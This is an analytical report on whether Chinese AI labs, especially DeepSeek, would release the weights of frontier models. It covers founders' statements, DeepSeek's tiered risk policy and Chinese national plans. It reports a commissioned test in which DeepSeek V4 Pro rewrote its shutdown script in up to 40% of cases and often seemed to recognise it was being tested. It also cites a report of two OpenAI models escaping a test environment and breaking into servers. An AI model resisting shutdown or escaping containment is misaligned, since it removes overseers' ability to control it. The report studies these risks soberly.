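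Chen Deli, one of Liang's researchers, spoke publicly about risk in November 2025, when he represented DeepSeek on a panel of six Hangzhou start-ups at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* contains the discussion. Reuters reported that Chen was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten many jobs within five to ten years and to take over most of the remaining work within ten to twenty, and he wanted technology companies to act as "defenders" of the public. He sounded more worried than Liang does in any remarks attributed to him, but he did not object to releasing weights or propose withholding a model.

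Yang has argued for continuing to develop AI while acknowledging that it might threaten people. At AGI-Next, whose speeches appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he described asking Kimi whether people should continue to develop such AI. He agreed with its response that stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. His argument was about building these systems, which a company could do without publishing them.

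### How well earlier statements predicted conduct

The table compares what leaders and companies said with what they did afterwards. It includes Meta, the American company that made the best-known case for open release.

| Who and when | Statement | Kind of commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin, early 2024 | Releasing a leading model would probably make no sense | General view | Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
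| Robin Li, Baidu, Apr 2024 | Open models will fall further behind | General view | Baidu released Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 |
| Liang Wenfeng, Jul 2024 | DeepSeek will not become closed | Company policy | DeepSeek has kept releasing its main models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, Jul 2024 | Open source is the path forward | Company policy | Meta launched a closed flagship in April 2026 |
| Baidu, Feb 2025 | Ernie 4.5 will be open on 30 June | Dated product promise | Kept |
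| Eddie Wu, Sept 2025 | Alibaba "firmly" chooses open source | Company policy | Qwen3-Max stayed closed, but Alibaba released a text-only Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 |
| Moonshot, Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights will follow by 4 November | Dated product promise | Kept |

A leader's general view of open models can change quickly. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told developers in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind. In February 2025 he told financial analysts that DeepSeek had taught him how much opening the best models could help adoption. Baidu opened Ernie 4.5 as promised but kept Ernie 5.0 closed that November, so the company had acted on Li's new view for nine months.

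Promises with a date are easier to keep because the company has usually finished the model and decided what to do with it. They do little to predict what a company will do with a model that does not exist yet. Any promise about AGI would have to be general, and general promises have been kept less often.

The comparison with Meta gives more reason to be cautious about relying on Liang's word, because Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument. In his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, since the company did not depend on selling access to models. A year later, in a letter on what he called personal superintelligence, he wrote that such systems raised new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence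 laboratory, without publishing the weights.

Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, but Meta still retreated from its open policy. Liang has similar control over DeepSeek. Meta's retreat also had commercial causes, including heavy spending on researchers and computing power after Llama 4's disappointing reception. Zuckerberg had already said in an April 2024 podcast interview that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible. Liang has stated no such condition, which could mean that he is more committed to open release or that he has thought less about that situation.

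Liang's record is better than Meta's. DeepSeek has released its main models in the more than two years since the Waves interview. He told the investors that DeepSeek publishes the same model it serves, and this has been true since, except for a short delay in releasing V4 Pro's weights in August 2026. He also said he wanted to help others run DeepSeek's models, and the company's later release of DeepInfer is consistent with that.

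But he has not kept to every principle. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) attributes to him the rule "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", and points out that the 2026 funding round broke it. In the 2024 interview he had said only that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, because the problem was chips, not money. He dropped the rule when DeepSeek wanted far more chips than his hedge fund could buy. He has not yet faced a comparable need to give up openness.

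### Who was listening

Liang was speaking to current and potential investors. His financial argument answered their obvious worry that a company cannot earn a return if it gives away its product. He had less reason to raise the possibility that a future model might be too valuable to publish. But he did not invent his ambition to build AGI for investors. He had already described building AGI as probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), when High-Flyer provided all the funding.

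The investors also included a Chinese state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which contributed RMB1 billion, or about 2% of the round, according to Sinocism's list. Liang nevertheless seems to have spoken with little thought for officials or foreign regulators. According to ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek could acquire "noncompliant chips", a remark a founder would not want published. If the transcript is accurate, it is therefore better evidence of his real opinions about openness than a conference speech would be, though he was still partly pitching to investors.

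The leak led DeepSeek to tell prospective investors within days that it was suspending its second funding round, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. DeepSeek still completed a large round in October, but other founders will have noticed the risk of speaking freely, even in private.

Chinese founders also face political pressure over what they say publicly. Xi Jinping and other officials have praised open source, so a founder who endorses it takes no political risk. Announcing that strong models should stay secret would contradict the official line, and it would be foolish to promise to publish AGI whatever the government thought. At AGI-Next, Tang Jie made a mild request of the government, for a better business environment and less pressure on start-ups, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation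 Models*. If a company decided to keep its best research model private, outsiders would probably learn of it from a delayed or missing release before they heard it from the founder.

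## Company safety rules for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its first written conditions for withholding a model's weights. The company still intends to release most of its models. But if a model matches the world's best in a dangerous ability, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless its own analysis finds a margin of safety. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open, and did not mention such a condition. Other Chinese developers have published less detailed rules or none, and no Chinese company appears to have a public rule specifically for models that automate AI research.

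### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek published its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. The fullest press account is Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It rates a model separately on each, regardless of the model's overall benchmark rank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre general scores could therefore face the strictest conditions if it were very good at hacking.

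DeepSeek approves hosted service and the release of weights separately, so it can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. It does this because its guardrails, the filters that screen requests and answers on its servers, do not come with the weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will run tests without those guardrails, in all four areas, on every model it plans to open.

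The tests cover what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that can deceive people but rarely does is less worrying than one that does so readily. DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models available only through controlled channels such as an API. The result determines the model's tier in that area.

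| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

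A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept. The red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after mitigation and how far that is from the line. DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

DeepSeek's staff must record the likelihood and severity of each possible harm, and how uncertain both estimates are. They must also record the model's cumulative contribution and its marginal contribution, which presumably means what it adds to the risk from existing models. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not proceed with the release. It can then pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

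A new ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) confirms that the committee must approve weight releases at both L2 and L3, and that it may invite outside experts when needed.

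### What the tiers would have meant for V4 Pro

A week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a test of DeepSeek's current large model that DeepSeek had commissioned. The assessment compares the August version of V4 Pro with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area it tested. On that evidence, V4 Pro would be in L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could release it without a red-line analysis.

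Yet the model behaved worse in some respects than expected for its tier. In tests of whether it would accept being switched off, V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. When attackers kept adjusting their prompts to get around its safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloaded the model would not have them.

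Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The result still shows why capability alone is an incomplete measure of risk. Press accounts differ on whether the policy's tiers measure risk or capability. Cheng describes an L1 model as having lower risk than the strongest open model, while 刘 and Yicai Global describe it as having lower capability. If 刘 and Yicai Global are right, a weak but badly behaved model would only have to pass the ordinary safety assessment before release.

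Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, so it could observe the model without guardrails but not how it would behave if someone retrained the weights. DeepSeek had published those weights in August, about three months before the results, so the assessment could not have influenced the release.

### Whether the policy covers automated research

Automated AI research is not one of DeepSeek's four risk areas, but it might come under one of them, loss of control, which 刘 describes as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, lists "autonomous self-replication and self-improvement" under loss of control. Cheng's longer account does not, although it discusses self-improving AI as an industry-wide worry. The ChinaTechNews article also puts DeepSeek in Beijing instead of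 Hangzhou, so it is rather weak evidence of the policy's exact wording.

DeepSeek might still test for self-improvement under that heading. Concordia AI did, and found that V4 Pro had limited ability to improve itself, copy itself or act covertly over long periods. Chinese standards officials have also begun to discuss self-improvement. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes recursive self-improvement as an emerging trend that calls for vigilance.

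But a foreign laboratory could download a Chinese model and use it to design better models while its staff remained fully in control. This might be what worries Beijing most, and a test for loss of control would miss it. The laboratory need not be planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon either. None of the four risk areas clearly covers this use, so DeepSeek's committee could approve the release of a model capable of it without breaking its own rules. If anyone stopped the release, it would probably be for commercial or political reasons.

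The tiers also apply only to hosted services and downloads. DeepSeek could use a model for its own research without either approval, even if the committee refused to release the weights. The company promises to protect its model parameters against theft, which would matter more once it had a model it did not want others to have.

### One model in three different tiers

Suppose DeepSeek did count research ability under loss of control and had a model that could do most of an AI researcher's tasks. The model scores 80 on a test of research ability. (All scores here are invented.) Its tier would depend on what other developers had already made available.

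| What others offer | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing as good | 50 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| A better closed model | 50 | 90 | 80 | L2 |
| A better closed model and a better open one | 85 | 90 | 80 | L1 |

If DeepSeek's model were the best in the world, the company could publish it only with a documented safety margin. Once a closed developer offered a better model, the committee could approve a release under the L2 conditions. If another company then published the weights of a model that scored 85, DeepSeek's model would need only the ordinary assessment, even though its abilities had not changed.

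DeepSeek has not said that it expects its conditions to loosen in this way, but its definitions allow it. The company could even loosen them itself by publishing the model at L2, because a later model that scored 79 would then be in L1. Two developers with similar rules could each use the other's latest release to justify their own next one, and eventually publish models more capable than either would have released in a single step.

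This comparison fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that an open model's risk depends on its substitutes. The argument is weaker if the stronger model's licence or size keeps many people from using it, or if the two models are good at different things.

The red-line analysis limits this loosening because a red line need not move when competitors release something. At L2, DeepSeek should refuse to publish a research model that would create an intolerable risk, even if a closed developer already sells a better one. The record of cumulative contribution could also help reviewers notice when several small contributions had added up to a large one. However, DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis at L1, so one careless release by any developer could move a whole class of models to L1, where reviewers would have to rely on the ordinary assessment to identify the dangerous ones.

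Secrecy at American companies would have the opposite effect. DeepSeek compares its models with those that outsiders can use, so it could not count a research system that OpenAI or Anthropic kept for its own staff. If the American companies stopped selling their best research models, a DeepSeek model could reach L3 while still well behind their internal ones. DeepSeek would then apply its strictest conditions to a model that could do little to help the leading American laboratories.

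Many other developers use fixed thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, describes thresholds for abilities that include automated AI research and development. As a model approaches a threshold, the developer commits to protecting its weights against increasingly capable thieves. A company could hardly keep that commitment while offering the same weights for download. Relative standards also exist outside China. METR (2025) describes a safety framework that requires strong protection of unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model.

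### The framework behind the red lines

According to the ChinaTechNews article, DeepSeek refers to red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. It is separate from the framework on open-weight models that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. The Shanghai framework pairs red lines with yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is approaching an unacceptable risk.

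Researchers have used the approach to test models in seven areas, including uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development, which they treat separately from self-replication and deception. In this respect their tests are closer to American safety policies than to DeepSeek's four broad areas. DeepSeek's committee could adopt the same category if it wanted a red line for AI research, but a line limited to "uncontrolled" research would not cover a foreign laboratory that competently directed the model's work.

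In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed general AI safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks, but set no capability level above which weights must stay private. Such a limit may have seemed remote at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 just as OpenAI was announcing the much stronger o3.

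Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This commitment is closer to a rule about releasing weights, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

### What the other developers have

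Moonshot has stated a limit only for hacking. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports. This too is a relative standard, and it is looser than DeepSeek's. Moonshot could publish a model that was better at hacking than every other open model, with no further conditions, as long as a closed model was better still. Moonshot has not applied this standard to AI research. If it did, it could release models that were as good at research as the American companies' best, but not better.

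Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the environments where the model practised tasks. It announced this about a week after the government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, but it must have started earlier, since retraining a model of this size takes longer than that. The company may still have known what officials were planning. K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so it may retain much of what K3 learned about hacking, and anyone can still download K3 itself.

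Z.ai has a written framework and has acted in line with it at least once, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights in August for safety tests. However, the framework is more a guide for the industry than a promise about particular Z.ai models. Alibaba and MiniMax do not appear to have published any rule about when they would withhold weights for safety reasons.

Few Chinese developers publish the test results that would let outsiders judge such decisions. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, nine of which had results available by launch. A total that large must include many small models and minor variants, so the record is probably better for recent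 flagships. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish.

DeepSeek used to be one of the more secretive companies. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, without disclosing what it covered. Experts attributed such secrecy partly to Beijing's sensitivity about AI dangers. DeepSeek became considerably more open when it commissioned Concordia AI and published its own policy within two weeks of each other, which also gave its competitors a model to copy.

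### Who could hold DeepSeek to its rules

DeepSeek's staff write the rules, run the tests and decide whether a model passes. The company requires its evaluation teams to be organisationally independent of those managing releases, according to the ChinaTechNews article. But the committee includes people from the model and product teams, who will often want to launch, and Liang controls the company. An outside expert attends only by invitation.

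The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, which is understandable because nobody can reliably quantify the danger of an AI research model. But two reviewers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the safety margin was large enough, without either violating the policy. Cheng considers quantifying this margin one of the main unsolved problems.

Outsiders will be able to check some of DeepSeek's conduct. Each new model card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. Anyone can also estimate the model's tier by comparing it with its rivals on public benchmarks. If DeepSeek released a model clearly at the frontier in hacking and the card did not mention a safety margin, the omission would be obvious. But the company has no duty to publish the full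 analysis behind the margin, so outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had judged it carefully or to suit itself.

American companies' policies have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five of them have fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It also urges Anthropic to restore its weakened commitments to pause development. DeepSeek could revise its policy just as easily, and 刘 doubts that any company will keep such promises when they conflict with its commercial interests.

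Foreign regulators might give DeepSeek a stronger reason to comply. The four risk areas in its policy closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests that DeepSeek wrote the policy partly with European rules in mind. An EU regulator could ask DeepSeek for unpublished evidence. But European rules mainly address harm to the public, so they are unlikely to stop a release on the grounds that it would help one of China's competitors.

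The committee could also make it easier for Beijing to intervene discreetly. An official who objected to a release could tell DeepSeek privately, and the company could then announce that its own review had found the safety margin too small. Since DeepSeek does not have to publish the analysis, outsiders might never learn whether the company or the state made the decision.

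## Open source in national plans and leaders' speeches since 2017

Chinese leaders have endorsed open source in AI since 2017, but no national plan or leader's speech appears to require companies to publish their models' weights. At first, officials valued open source mainly as a way for Chinese institutions to catch up by sharing their work. They later treated it as the basis of a domestic software industry, and since about 2023 they have increasingly presented it to developing countries as a benefit of working with China. In 2026, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's theory journal warned publicly that people might lose control of AI. Official texts discuss open source and loss of control separately, so it is unclear from them whether Beijing would allow the release of a model able to automate AI research.

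### How to read a Chinese policy text

A text's authority depends on who issued it. A five-year plan ranks near the top, because the Party leadership proposes its goals and the national legislature passes it. Ministries then base more detailed plans on it, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese documents. But five-year plans are mostly guidance, and the Tony Blair Institute notes that their Chinese name changed in 2006 from *jihua* to the less prescriptive *guihua*. The State Council, China's cabinet, can direct ministries and provinces by issuing "opinions". A technical committee's framework is only advice unless a regulator adopts it, and an essay in a Party journal may express the leadership's view or just that of its editors.

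Xi's words matter more than anyone else's, partly because other people use them to support their own cases. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that citing Xi helps officials in regulatory disputes and researchers in grant applications. Offices that disagree about open models could therefore each quote Xi's main speech on AI to support their position.

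Officials also keep slogans for years while the technology changes. "Open source and openness" meant shared software and research in 2017 but now refers largely to model weights. The meaning of "controllable" has changed too. According to Sheehan, officials in the 2010s used it for the vague idea that the state should control the country's AI technology. The fear that people could lose control of AI itself became explicit in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the word for industrial systems. An old phrase in a new document may therefore express a new policy or be there out of habit.

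A policy text can endorse both development and security without ranking them. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development. Webster finds the same balance in China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which commits the state to "equal emphasis" on both. An official could approve one model and block its successor, and both decisions could be consistent with these goals.

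### From catching up to a domestic industry

The State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, aiming to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. "Open-Source and Open" is one of the plan's four basic principles in the translation published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’*, 2017). Under that heading, the State Council advocates "the concept of open-source sharing" and wants companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together. In the same paragraph, it supports exchanging technology between civilian and military projects and taking a more active part in global research.

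The State Council admitted in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software. Sharing would spread the benefit of whatever Chinese researchers did produce. Webster observes that the drafters could not have foreseen large language models, because Google researchers had only just published the design that made them possible. The principle therefore cannot have been a decision about the weights of such models. The State Council also wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Sharing served that aim while China was behind, but might undermine it if a Chinese company took the lead.

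The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress passed in March 2021, turned the general principle into support for particular institutions. In the published outline, which is the full, authoritative version according to CSET, the government promises to support open-source communities for digital technology and improve the intellectual-property and legal rules they depend on. It also encourages companies to open their source code. The industry ministry followed with a software plan that aimed for "two or three open source communities with international influence", according to TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push*. The ministry blamed China's weak position on a lack of open-source foundations (non-profit bodies that look after shared projects), too little control of the underlying technology, a weak open-source culture and inadequate policy support.

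The main purpose at this stage was self-reliance in software. A company that depends on a foreign operating system can lose access to it, as Huawei lost Google's services for its new phones after American sanctions in 2019. Using code that anyone may copy reduces this risk, especially if Chinese organisations run the project. The same reasoning now applies to AI models, since a Chinese factory that has downloaded Qwen does not depend on an American API. But this is a reason to share models among Chinese users, and the government could achieve self-reliance without letting foreign laboratories download the weights.

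### Open source as foreign policy

Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a single line encouraging open-source AI, according to Sheehan. It also criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and called for AI to always remain under human control. Expert advisers to the science ministry had apparently first used that last phrase in a 2021 ethics document. Chinese policy therefore combined openness with human control well before Chinese open models came close to the frontier, so their pairing in 2026 is not in itself a reaction to stronger models.

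The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gave officials a much more attractive technology to offer other countries. That April, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. It holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on one policy issue. In the state media summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, Xi stresses self-reliance, including better domestic chips and software, and calls for new AI laws and risk monitoring.

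At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang told a foreign audience that China would "actively promote" open-source AI and was willing to share its advances, particularly with developing countries, Seed Daily reported. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Geopolitechs (2025) counts as one of the event's two biggest highlights. The plan supports cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for those communities and the open flow of non-sensitive technical resources. A government that considered a model sensitive could therefore withhold it and still comply with the plan.

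In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. They were meant to spread the use of AI throughout society, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. The State Council supports communities that bring together models, tools and datasets, and wants Chinese open-source projects to gain international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' professional records. These incentives matter much more to a student or lecturer than to a company deciding whether to publish its best model.

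The following month, the standards committee TC260 addressed the risks of open source in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It was concerned that flaws in an open base model could spread to products built on it and that criminals could adapt such a model, but it did not propose ending open release. Sheehan quotes the framework's general definition of AI risk, which ranges from faulty algorithms and poor training data to misuse with "catastrophic risks".

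By July 2026, diplomacy had become the most prominent official use of open models. Tan reports that nearly 30 countries had joined the new cooperation organisation, and China had released an action plan to promote its open-source models overseas. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as Beijing's argument for its vision of global governance. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Diplomacy gives the state a reason to let foreigners download Chinese models, which the goal of self-reliance alone did not.

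### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The clearest support for open source came in the government work report that accompanied the plan. In it, the government credited Chinese models with leading the global open-source AI ecosystem and promised to "support the development of open-source AI communities". News summaries do not always separate the two documents. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, which relays Reuters coverage, attributes explicit support for these communities to the draft plan. The difference matters somewhat because a work report sets priorities for only one year.

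Chorzempa observes that the plan would not stop a company such as Alibaba from becoming more closed. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, says the plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes and partners on state-funded projects. China IP Law Update's *IP Excerpts from China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) includes a translated passage that encourages AI companies to find more uses for their technology overseas. A company could do that by selling access to a closed model.

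The table compares how these texts support open source.

| Text | Issuer | Support for open source |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | State Council | General principle of sharing |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, 2021 | National People's Congress | Backing for communities, better legal rules |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, Jul 2025 | Chinese government | Proposals for cooperation between countries |
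| "AI Plus" opinions, Aug 2025 | State Council | Backing for communities, academic credit |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Sept 2025 | TC260 | Advice on risks |
| Government work report, Mar 2026 | State Council | Backing for communities |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, Mar 2026 | National People's Congress | Help with computing costs, for open and closed developers alike |

None of these texts requires companies to release their weights. The money in the 15th plan goes mainly towards AI in general. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the same DigiChina collection, lists state purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power and lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms. Major banks are also lending more to technology companies. These measures could help an open developer afford its next model, but they help closed developers just as much. The government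 could encourage companies to release weights by making cheap computing conditional on it, but it does not appear to have done so.

The plan also cautiously commits China to "explore" artificial general intelligence, which several company founders describe as their main goal. For emerging industries in general, it proposes "trigger-based regulation". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that regulators using this approach let innovation go ahead and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. She says the state has already taken a similarly tolerant attitude to generative AI. The approach suits online services better than published weights, because nobody can recall the weights once harm appears.

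### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official English text of his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), one of his four main points is about openness and includes a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Immediately afterwards, he says that AI must be "secure and controllable", and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". Near the end, he adds that governments must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control".

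Sheehan reads the line on open source as a restatement of existing policy. He would have expected a stronger endorsement from a fully committed leadership, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was aimed at foreign governments. Xi also began his conclusion with a proverb about wise people adapting to change. This suggested to Sheehan that the policy might change if the technology did, though he admits he could be reading too much into it. His suspicion is reasonable, but Xi might also have given the policy only one line because he considers it settled.

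Xi's remarks about danger were newer. In the DigiChina collection on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls them his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. He had raised a similar concern in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. She attributes the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which made the dangers seem less distant, and to China's wish to be taken seriously as a leader in global governance.

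It is less clear what Xi thinks might go wrong. Sheehan warns that the Chinese phrase for loss of control can also describe an AI-powered industrial system that malfunctions. Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders fear, as many foreign safety researchers do, that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. She points to an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, from the day before the speech. Its idea of human control was broader and included preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI.

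The English version might also give the impression that Xi put safety first. In it, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, as Sheehan notes, he used the standard formula that gives equal weight to development and security.

Xi's concrete promises to developing countries were 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these involved frontier models, and China could keep them all with models much weaker than Kimi K3. Xi did not say which models Chinese companies would publish.

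### Qiushi on loss of control and an intelligence explosion

A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on a security incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong (2026) reports a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, and attributes the incident to America's lack of attention to safety. Zhong still urges countries to encourage open source and, on that basis, to build laws and warning systems that keep AI under human control. Zhong does not consider whether these two aims might conflict, and the incident gave little reason to, since OpenAI had not published either model's weights.

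The journal itself carried a stronger warning on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing also writes that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes the limits of their abilities hard to predict with traditional assessments. If so, a rule allowing the release of models below a certain level of ability would be difficult to apply.

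An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid increase in ability as AI systems improve AI. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, so the essay might be describing fast progress in general rather than AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI seems the more likely meaning because of the remark about self-evolution, but the essay never explains how the explosion would happen.

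jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though some readers may see it as the journal's own opinion and not as a change of policy. The editors were willing to draw attention to the warning, which the journal's website republished on 27 November in the first part of the essay, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This version leaves out the recommendations, and neither version calls for slower development. The scientist Zeng Yi had gone further in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, where he said it would be better to slow down slightly and make superintelligent AI safe. His opinion does not commit the leadership, even though a Party newspaper printed it.

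The November essay mentions open source four times, each time outside the passage on an intelligence explosion. Qing complains that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. But Qing also regrets that political rivalry has obstructed cooperation on open-source sharing, and wants countries to share tools for making AI safer. Unlike Zhong's commentary in July, the essay does not repeat Xi's call to encourage open source. The omission could mean that support is cooling, but the essay is about the difficulties of governing AI, so Qing had less reason to include the call.

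Qing recommends computing support, training and lightweight applications for developing countries. This advice suits countries with few data centres, and they could often follow it with smaller models. The diplomatic case for openness therefore does not clearly extend to the largest models, which few of these countries could run themselves.

### The planning ministry's life-cycle standards

Two weeks before the *Qiushi* essay, the planning ministry had described more practical measures. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its department for innovation, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's entire life cycle. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of his answer. Wang also promised "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision,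 and time for companies to adjust to new rules. The ministry will encourage developers to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Most of these measures were still plans, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China had no national law specifically on AI.

Standards for an open-weight model's whole life cycle could require tests before publication, or warnings to users about flaws discovered later. Wang did not discuss publishing weights in the answer Zhou reported. His statement therefore shows that officials want more supervision of AI, but not how they would supervise open releases.

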